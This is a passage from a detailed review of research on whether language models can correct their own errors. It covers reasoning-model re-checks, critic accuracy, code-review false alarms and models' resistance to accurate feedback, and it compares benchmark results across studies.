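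DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems normally and 89.3% after errors were planted. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B, a much smaller model, from 88.0% to 10.8%. Most of the models usually failed to recover on GSM8K, although many of the planted errors contradicted the question. Silver and colleagues emphasise, fairly, that even models without reasoning training sometimes recover unprompted.

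QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, recovered from errors more often in its own writing than in another model's. It solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when it continued its own corrupted text and 24.0% when it continued a different model's. R1 did about equally well in both cases. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training had tied its habit of checking to its own style of writing.

### Do reasoning models' re-checks change their answers?

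Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it before they reply. This is intrinsic self-correction without separate prompts, and R1's recovery from planted errors would suggest that it works. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured it on the models' own answers. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks and used another model to mark every point where a possible final answer appeared.

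More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Those shares exaggerate the failure, because many re-checks concerned answers that were already correct. The change in accuracy is a better measure of their effect. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points from the first answer to the last, while the re-checks used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

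Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first solution in a trace with the alternatives that followed it, for five models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Their figures imply that later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of the wrong first ones. For every model on both benchmarks, later solutions replaced a correct first solution with a wrong one in more cases than they corrected a wrong one.

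Both studies find that further work rarely rescues a wrong answer, but they disagree about whether it helps on balance. This may be partly because Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, while the other study evaluated later solutions in the trace, which the model may not submit. If a model tried a second method, got a wrong result and returned to its correct first answer, only the other study would count that as a loss.

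d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of more than a million traces. Such changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers triggered a change at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy reliably improved. This suggests that timing is part of the problem, because models do not reconsider when it would be most useful.

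Whether a re-check corrects an error also depends on its content. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning without diagnosing an error. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain what had gone wrong and change its strategy. With this prompt, the models solved 43 of the 62 cases.

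That result shows that the models could often repair an error when prompted to look for its cause, but the same prompt might not raise overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues used the answer key to select the 62 cases, so the prompt had no chance to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They also report no control in which the model simply tried again.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models benefit from another prompted round of correction after their own checks. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench and concluded that the extra benefit is marginal. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1's reasoning. Its scores changed little on most tasks. However, QwQ improved on most datasets, so the conclusion does not hold for every reasoning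 model they tested. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested explicit revision on several newer reasoning models, and its results also varied by task.

### Gains that may not be corrections

CorrectBench's results for models in general are much more favourable to self-correction than those of the 2023 experiment. Two intrinsic methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification (in which the model writes and answers questions that test its draft), improved average accuracy on almost every dataset. The largest gains were on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%.

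The starting score is suspicious because GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. If the benchmark kept that format, many first answers may have failed for reasons other than bad reasoning, such as a missing or unreadable final choice. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes how a revision can appear to correct an answer when it only makes the answer readable to the scoring program, for instance because the first attempt ran out of tokens. The paper divides the change in accuracy into one part due to content and two due to format, which CorrectBench does not do.

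Gains from self-correction on hard questions do not carry over to easier ones, because a model that already answers most questions correctly has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. Tie and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on answers pooled from several models. On GPQA, it fixed 31.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, it fixed 52.1% and spoiled 6.7%. At Claude's own starting accuracy, these rates would add about 19 points on GPQA (from 32.3%) and almost nothing on HotpotQA (from 88.3%).

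### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

Stav and colleagues asked in June 2026 which tasks suit intrinsic self-correction. When they pooled results from five models, revision significantly improved scores on every benchmark. The clearest gains were on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. One of their formulas has 40 clauses and 19 variables, which can be set in 524,288 ways, but checking a proposed setting only requires finding a true term in each clause.

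Revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all SAT questions. The share reached 13.25% on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The error correction and introduction rates in the table below differ far more.

| Model | SAT: wrong drafts fixed | SAT: correct drafts lost | HLE: wrong drafts fixed | HLE: correct drafts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
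| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |

On SAT, the models kept nearly all their correct answers and fixed at least half of the wrong ones, as they should if the critique works. On HLE, they lost most of their correct answers, and their accuracy still rose by 2.5 to 7 points only because so few drafts had been correct. Claude first answered 22 of 200 HLE questions correctly. After revision, it kept only 5 of those answers and corrected 22 wrong ones, so it seems to have guessed again more than repaired its earlier answers.

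The study's results on BBEH have a different weakness. The first prompt asked for a single letter or a short string, whereas the revision prompt let the model think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no information about the task, but being allowed to reason is also an advantage. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced, which is the third fault in the earlier studies. The HLE prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning both times.

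The study also has no majority-voting baseline. Voting would suit SAT poorly, because valid answers to the same formula can differ. A fairer baseline would use the same number of calls to generate fresh attempts and check each against the formula. Without it, the SAT results show that a second pass helps, but not whether revising an answer works better than starting over.

To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rate, from 1 to 100, how verifiable each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks is without outside information. Average gains tended to be larger on more verifiable tasks (Spearman's ρ = 0.65, where 1 means the rankings match exactly). They also tended to be larger on tasks that required more reasoning (ρ = 0.54), as expected if the model had room to reason only in the second pass.

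More verifiable sub-tasks tended to gain more, but not always. Movie recommendation, which scored 8 for verifiability, fit the pattern and lost 4.3 points. But bracket matching, the most verifiable sub-task with a score of 83, gained only 3.1 points, while logic-grid puzzles scored 36 and gained the most, 16.2 points. The correlation between verifiability and gain was significant for three of the five models individually and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro (ρ = 0.13), which had less room to improve.

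Revision can make answers worse when there is no clear test of correctness, as in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so frequent revision was not harmful in itself.

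Prompt wording may also help explain why these results are better than those from 2023. Huang and colleagues asked the model to review its "previous answer", while Stav and colleagues presented the draft as a "proposed answer" on BBEH and as another player's suggestion in two of the games. Tsui found that models fix more errors in text that is not their own. However, Stav and colleagues also used newer models, and no study here varies the wording, the model and the task one at a time.

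### What the negative finding still supports

The 2023 result is still good reason to doubt prompted self-review on mathematical word problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions, particularly when most first answers are already right. In such cases, checking an answer often requires the same knowledge or reasoning as producing it, and when the two attempts disagree, the model has no independent way to decide between them. The HLE results fit this account despite their higher final scores, as do the re-checks in reasoning models, which seldom correct a wrong answer in competition mathematics.

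Models can correct their own errors on some reasoning tasks. On SAT, the models corrected many errors with little loss. Critique can also help in pipelines that use voting. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) had a model refine several answers, then took a majority vote. Individual refinements were noisy, but voting suppressed many of the isolated losses. Adding an explicit critique stage improved results in most settings, for example from 44.9% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

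The evidence suggests but does not establish that the errors come from the critic rather than the author. False alarms explain the transcripts from 2023, and the SAT results show that revision works well when the model has a reliable way to judge its draft. But SAT answers may also be easier to repair, since the check identifies exactly which clauses fail, and the same model acted as both author and critic in all these experiments.

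## Wrong and missing critiques

The argument that the critic is the bottleneck has two parts: models judge drafts poorly, and they revise well once they know where the error is.

### Early evidence against the critic

Madaan and colleagues made an early version of the argument. They read 70 Self-Refine runs on mathematics and code optimisation, half of them successful and half not. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% of the failures came from a refiner that mishandled good feedback. (No whole number of cases out of 35 gives 33%, so the exact counts are uncertain, but 6% is about two cases.)

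Like any count of failures, this tally understates the refiner's faults. The successful runs help correct for this, since 61% of them followed accurate feedback. If half of all revisions succeeded, as in the sample, the critique was sound in about 34% of runs, and the refiner succeeded in 91% of those. If only one in ten succeeded, the critique was sound in about 12% of runs, and the refiner succeeded in 53% of those. The critic is less reliable than the refiner in both cases, but in the second the refiner is far less reliable than its 6% share of failures suggests.

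In mathematics, the main problem was missed errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of problems, but only about 75% of its drafts were right, so it missed at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Self-Refine raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, though such a source also keeps the model from revising correct drafts.

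The second part of the argument did not hold for a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. Even when Madaan and colleagues gave this small open model oracle feedback, it often repeated its draft or invented a conversation.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2024 and concluded that the bottleneck is generating feedback. They found no sound evidence that prompted models can correct their own best answers on general tasks, but wide agreement that models can refine an answer when the feedback is reliable. They allowed exceptions for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check one name at a time.

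The survey's conclusion combines studies that used different models and tasks. Reliable outside feedback usually prevents false alarms as well as improving diagnosis. The survey is good evidence that better feedback helps, but it does not compare that benefit with that of a better author model. Kamoi and colleagues recommend scoring the feedback directly as well as the final answers.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

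Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of problem, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were plain to an ordinary reader. A program marked the solutions to the fifth kind, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

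Five models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with overall accuracy of 52.87% when the prompt asked about each step in turn. GPT-4 Turbo reached 48.3% and PaLM 2 24.7%, while Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 stayed below 17%. When GPT-4 had to reason about every step, it scored 91% on tracking objects but 10% on logical deduction.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake when given its true location, using a method called backtracking. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step with more randomness until it produced something different, up to a limit of eight tries, and let it finish from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random location.

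The table sets these results beside PaLM 2's own accuracy at finding mistakes, which is a range because it depended on the prompt.

| Task | Finds first mistake | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 12–16% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 18–56% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
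| Logical deduction | 7–38% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 22–24% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 11–18% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the mistake's true location helped on every task, but part of the gain came from trying again. With a random location, there were roughly half as many fixes on most tasks, so the remaining 7 to 24 points depended on knowing where the mistake was. Even with the true location, the procedure can lose right answers, because a solution may contain a mistake and still reach the right result.

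As with any revision, the net effect depends on starting accuracy, which Tyen and colleagues illustrate with an object-tracking task. At the measured rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, revision would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the break-even formula, revision stops helping at a starting accuracy of about 87%. That figure is rough because the loss rate comes from only 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

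Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is identifying mistakes, but the PaLM 2 figures support this only for some tasks and prompts. The share of wrong answers that get fixed would rise to the figure in the third column with a perfect critic, and to about the figure in the second column with a perfect author. With every prompt, the critic is weaker than the author on word sorting, and the author is weaker on arithmetic. On the other three tasks, the critic is clearly weaker with the simplest prompt but as good as the author or better with the best prompt.

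This comparison is limited because the location scores include some solutions without mistakes and PaLM 2 was judging its own work. More importantly, backtracking gives the author a location but no explanation. The model is asked to rewrite a step without being told that it made a mistake. A full critique might lead to more repairs, which would be stronger evidence that the critic is the source of the errors. But backtracking also forces the author to change the faulty step, so the experiment cannot show whether an author would accept the same correction if it were offered only as advice.

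An imperfect locator can still be useful. Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of different accuracy and found that the gains exceeded the losses on most tasks once accuracy reached about 60% to 70%. None of the five models reached that level overall.

### Replacing the critic with a programmer

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, came closer to a full replacement test, because their critics wrote explanations. They recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, and collected two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. GPT-4 remained the author, the drafts stayed the same, and the tests had already shown that every program was wrong, so the experiment isolates the effect of diagnosis.

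| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues also read the feedback and found GPT-4's obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases and the participants' in 7 of 80. That difference could explain almost the whole gain from human feedback. Assuming repairs succeeded only after accurate feedback, GPT-4 repaired 56% of programs when its own explanation was accurate and 58% when a person's was. Only two of the participants' 80 comments contained pseudocode or Python, so they were not simply supplying the code.

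By the same arithmetic, a perfect critic would raise the success rate only to a little under 60%, because GPT-4 fails to use or carry out about four in ten accurate explanations. A perfect author working from GPT-4's explanations would reach 60%. Diagnosis and repair were therefore about equally serious weaknesses. These estimates depend on a quick reading of which explanations were accurate, and they don't separate out the hardest problems, on which 85% of repairs failed even with human feedback.

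Olausson and colleagues also had stronger models critique programs written by weaker ones, pairing Code Llama with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. In each pairing, the weaker model did better with the stronger model's feedback than with its own, and better than when it used the same number of attempts to write new programs. When one model wrote and critiqued the programs, repair had little or no advantage over writing new programs. With GPT-4 on the harder problem set, ten drafts with one repair each did 5% better than writing new programs, but two drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse.

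### When the verdict matters more than the explanation

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, measured the value of a critic's verdict separately from that of its explanation. Their task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 wrote and checked colourings of 100 small graphs, with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

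GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100 graph-colouring problems on its first attempt, but only one after revising its answers in response to its own critiques. The critic's fault here was raising false alarms rather than missing errors. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the runs, but in 39 of them it then reported a conflict that didn't exist and sent the answer back for revision. The fortieth survived only because it came after the last round of feedback. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only two of 100 correct colourings.

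Letting an error-free program decide when to stop raised the score to about 40%. It made no significant difference whether the program reported only that the answer was wrong, named one conflict or listed them all. The score was also 40% when GPT-4 wrote its own unreliable critiques and the program decided when to stop, and when the program picked any correct answer from 15 independent attempts.

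The author usually acted on the critiques, changing the colours concerned 94% of the time after a true report of one conflict and just as often after a false one. But resolving one conflict rarely solved the whole graph. In this task, a reliable verdict improved results by more than 20 points over a single attempt, and adding a perfect explanation barely improved them further. More than half the graphs remained unsolved even with a full and accurate list of faults, and those failures originate with the author.

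*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the comparison on graph colouring, planning problems and Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4's self-critique made results worse in almost all of these domains because it rejected too many valid solutions. Resending GPT-4 the original question until a sound checker approved the answer kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback.

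Both studies used tasks whose answers are easy to check, the kind that Kamoi and colleagues regard as exceptions. GPT-4 evidently had difficulty with checks that are simple for a program. The models that Stav and colleagues tested on Boolean satisfiability in 2026 did much better at a similar kind of check, so this weakness may be limited to older models.

Explanations sometimes help. In Self-Refine's tests, replacing specific comments with generic ones lowered the score from 43.2 to 31.2 when ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, but by only 1.5 points in code optimisation. The benefit also varied by model in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), which tested small models that revise their own instructions after a failure. Feedback about the actual failure raised Qwen3-4B's repair rate by 20 points compared with feedback about a similar failure. For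 Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

### Newer tests of error location

Li's January 2026 study seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues. Li reports that how well a model detected errors did not predict how well it corrected them, and that hints about an error's location made every model perform worse. The study used 346 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, but DeepSeek wrote only 30 of them.

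| Model | Wrong solutions | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

Two models clearly did worse with hints, but DeepSeek corrected three more solutions with them. This contradicts the claim about every model, though the change is too small to mean much. The hints came from each model's own attempt to find the error. Li did not measure how often they were right, and acknowledges that inaccurate locations may explain the harm. Tyen and colleagues supplied true locations, so the two results are compatible. A model's own inaccurate hints can make its corrections worse, and the same model may still benefit from an accurate location.

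Differences between the prompts could also explain the result. The prompt without a hint required the model to check each step carefully. Li's appendix does not include the prompt with the hint, which may have required a less thorough check.

The claim about detection is weak for a different reason. It is based on overall rates for three models, but testing it requires checking whether a given model fixes the errors it has recognised more often than those it hasn't. The models may have made many of the corrections by solving the problem again. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, while three independent tries at their one-round rates would succeed at least once in 61% and 64% of cases, respectively.

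Current models locate errors much better in some settings. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for errors in reasoning without seeing the reference answer. A second model checked 48 of the locations it identified and confirmed 42 as errors. The second model also accepted 33 of the 42 replacement steps that GPT-6 Astra proposed for those errors. This test was more lenient than the one in 2023 because every solution was known to be wrong, which ruled out false alarms on correct solutions, and because a model rather than a person did the checking.

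Models still have difficulty finding the first mistake in a long task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models on records of software agents at work. On software engineering tasks, the models identified the exact first mistake in only 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. Their answers were often close, and counting those within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 21.9% to 48.7%.

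A critique that names a step close to the real mistake may be enough for a reviser that rereads the nearby steps, but not for one that restarts from the named step. If that step comes after the mistake, the mistake stays in the draft. Samanta and colleagues found that models tended to locate their own errors at later steps than stronger reference models did.

An early mistake makes later steps look wrong too, so a critic can correctly identify a faulty step but direct the author to a consequence of the mistake instead of its source. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, the best model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

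### Missed errors against false alarms

A critic that reports more errors will usually catch more real ones and raise more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that models caught more mistakes when asked to judge each step instead of the whole solution, but also rejected more solutions that had none. If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent across steps, it will approve a flawless ten-step solution 60% of the time and a flawless 24-step solution 29% of the time.

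An evaluator therefore needs both rates to judge a critic. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured them for ten current models reviewing code. BOBA consists of chains of 20 programming requests. An agent builds each change on its earlier work, and hidden tests decide whether the change is correct. For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all the code without knowing which model had written it.

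Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The table shows two of each kind. If every review ends in a decision, Youden's *J* is the share of wrong code rejected minus the share of correct code rejected. It is 0 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The last two columns apply each reviewer's rates to 100 implementations, 25 of them wrong, which is close to the mix the agents produced in the chains.

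| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* | Real errors reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 15 | 44 |

GPT-6 Astra caught the most errors, but only because it rejected about 59% of submissions. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught almost as many. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling wrong code from correct code, but even so, half of its complaints were false. Changing how strict these reviewers are would mostly trade missed errors for false complaints, or the reverse.

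GPT-4 acted on almost every false alarm in the graph experiment, but the coding agents usually kept correct code working. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. The small risk from each rejection still adds up over a chain. If half of 20 correct submissions are rejected and each rejection has a 2% chance of breaking the code, the chance of at least one break is 18%. In their experiment, rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit of reporting real errors, while rejecting one in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points.

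### Poor judgement or missing information?

A reviewer cannot apply a requirement it has not seen. The hidden tests in BOBA come from the projects' developers, and Claude models wrote the requests from those tests. Models also audited the requests, but people have not reviewed them. Some of the reviewers' mistakes may therefore come from requests that left the required behaviour unclear.

The best evidence for this comes from tests that four models wrote from the text of the request alone. When Cuadron and Gupta ran those tests on correct code by human developers, the code passed only 30% to 56% of the time. Some of the tests may have been bad, but a request with two reasonable readings would produce the same result. The strict reviewers' verdicts on their own code also fit this explanation. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations and 45% to 61% of other models'. They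 did not know who had written the code, so they may have been comparing it with their own reading of the request. That would also explain why they accepted most of their own wrong code, although they could also have missed the same errors when reviewing as when writing.

Other evidence points to poor judgement. For every wrong implementation, the same model also wrote a correct one for the same request, so the request contained enough information for at least one success. Agents also completed about 95% of requests when they could start from sound code. And a careful reviewer should have noticed some of the faults, such as parts of the request that the agent left out or new code that could never run.

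Neither point rules out missing information. Each pair came from a model that succeeded at a request in one attempt and failed in another, which an ambiguous request might cause. The agents' most common fault was to break behaviour unrelated to the requested change, which the request would not mention. A reviewer could look for such damage by comparing the old and new versions, but could not consult the tests that defined the old behaviour.

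The reported error rates are thus an upper limit on poor judgement in this setting. The study does not show exactly what share of the errors poor judgement caused, but repeating the reviews with the disputed behaviour spelled out would. The older experiments are less ambiguous because the prompts for the graph and reasoning problems contained everything the critic needed. GPT-4 still failed, though those results concern a model from 2023.

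Whatever the cause, reviewers in BOBA did not supply a reliable verdict. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a reliable verdict would help. When an agent's code failed the hidden tests for a request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The ten models repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests after receiving this message, compared with 8% to 30% during the next request without it. When the agents received the message after every failed request, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average.

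This replacement is similar to the sound checker in graph colouring, but here an explanation helped. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. Repeating the bare message helped less each time. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of failed requests repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, so more than 40% of the failures remained unrepaired even though the verdict was always correct.

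## Correct critiques that do not lead to a fix

Correct verdicts alone left many of the coding agents' failures unrepaired. A stronger claim is that the author model limits the loop even when the critic is nearly perfect and explains what is wrong. Vicuna-13B was an early example in Madaan and colleagues' tests. The main evidence about stronger models comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). *Feedback Friction* gave author models up to ten tries at a question and a critic that could see the right answer.

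### Ten tries with an informed critic

After each wrong answer, the critic received the answer key and the author's earlier attempts. It explained which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer. The critic was instructed not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced it with "[masked]" if it appeared anyway. The author then saw the question again with all its previous answers and the feedback on each. The loop ended at the first correct answer or after ten rounds. The author could repeat an earlier answer, whereas Tyen and colleagues' experiment on error location forced the author to rewrite the faulty step.

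The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024), broader mathematics (MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro), science questions (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. The critic had a worked solution for the mathematics, science and multiplication tasks, but only the final answer for the other four, so it had to supply the reasoning for those itself.

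Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback. The lowest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the model that wrote the answer also wrote the feedback, after seeing the correct answer. For the highest grade, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. Three Llama models received all three grades, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, received only the highest.

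Even with the best feedback, every author model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound advice it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% in base 16.

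Another model, o4-mini, then classified the errors that the two versions of Claude had left. The table shows the percentage of those errors in each category.

| Task | Author | Resistance to feedback | Bad feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4 | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 |
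| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 Thinking | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how models process corrective feedback, not the quality of the feedback or the difficulty of the problems.

### Does this make the author the bottleneck?

These percentages cover only the errors that remained after ten well-informed tries, not the many that the feedback fixed. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so explanations raised the number solved from 14 to 22, and a perfect author could have added at most the remaining eight. On GPQA, explanations added 10.6 points and brought Maverick to 96.5%, so a perfect author could have added at most 3.5 more.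 The comparison favours the bare verdict, the critic's lowest grade of feedback, because the verdict here was always correct and an ordinary critic's is not.

Feedback also improved the models' answers a good deal. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per trivia question from Llama 3.3 and selected 122 questions that it answered correctly no more than about a tenth of the time. Its accuracy on these rose from 4.1% to 75.4% over the rounds of feedback. Ten independent tries per question at a 4.1% success rate would have solved only about a third of them.

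Some of the percentages rest on very few cases. A gap of 15 to 25 points on AIME is roughly five to seven problems, so each "100%" in the AIME rows describes a handful of failures. The 85.7% to 14.3% split on GPQA matches six cases against one. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, which have larger samples, o4-mini attributed 25% to 31% of the remaining errors to the critic. One example is a legal question about an unpaid fire-insurance premium. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, that the insurer had an independent duty to pay, but its feedback argued that the duty probably depended on the premiums.

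The ceiling is not separate evidence of resistance, because it seems to come from the same classification. It drops when o4-mini attributes errors to the feedback, and the gap between the ceiling and the actual score is resistance by definition. Much therefore depends on o4-mini's judgement. Two people independently labelled a sample of errors, and Jiang and colleagues report 96% agreement with o4-mini. They describe samples of 50 errors per task, but a single run on 30 AIME problems could not produce that many, so the AIME check must have pooled several runs or used fewer errors.

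The answer key also stopped revision once an answer was correct, so the error introduction rate was zero by design. A model that changes its answer whenever anyone objects would do well under this rule. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports what happens when such a model is told that all its answers are wrong, including the correct ones. At the last stage of training, a chemistry model whose accuracy was 41.6% before the objections corrected 6.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 32.3% of its correct ones. Its accuracy fell by about 9 points, whereas it would have risen by nearly 4 if only the wrong answers had been challenged.

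### Rejection, misunderstanding and failed repair

"Resistance" covers any case where the author received clear, accurate feedback and stayed wrong. In the terms of the replacement test, it includes both failures of uptake and failures of repair. It has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What the author does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | understands the criticism but keeps its own view | ask whether it agrees, and why |
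| Misunderstanding | acts on a wrong reading of the criticism | before it revises, ask which step is wrong and what should replace it |
| Failed repair | knows what to change but makes another mistake | supply the corrected step and let it finish |

The most natural explanation for the results on multiple-choice questions is that the author model rejected the feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth try, even without an explanation of its error. Maverick had ten tries, with a truthful verdict after each, and still reached only 85.9%. Jiang and colleagues observed that author models often stayed with one or two options throughout. The verdict "the answer is wrong" is hard to misunderstand, and picking another letter takes no skill. Presumably the model reworked the question, reached the same conclusion and gave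 it more weight than the verdict.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature each round, generated 25 answers at a time, and discarded any that the author had already tried. Forcing variety this way improved accuracy compared with raising the temperature alone, though accuracy stayed below the ceiling. On a four-option question, this procedure can fail over ten rounds only if the author repeatedly produces 25 answers that contain no new option, or none that the scoring program can read.

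Rejecting feedback is not always a fault. In one published example of resistance, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. GPT-4.1 mini told Scout to look for the crop that was "actually the catalyst", without naming a crop or giving any fact against wheat, and Scout kept its answer. Accounts of the Green Revolution commonly begin with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so Scout had little reason to change its answer. The answer key itself may be doubtful.

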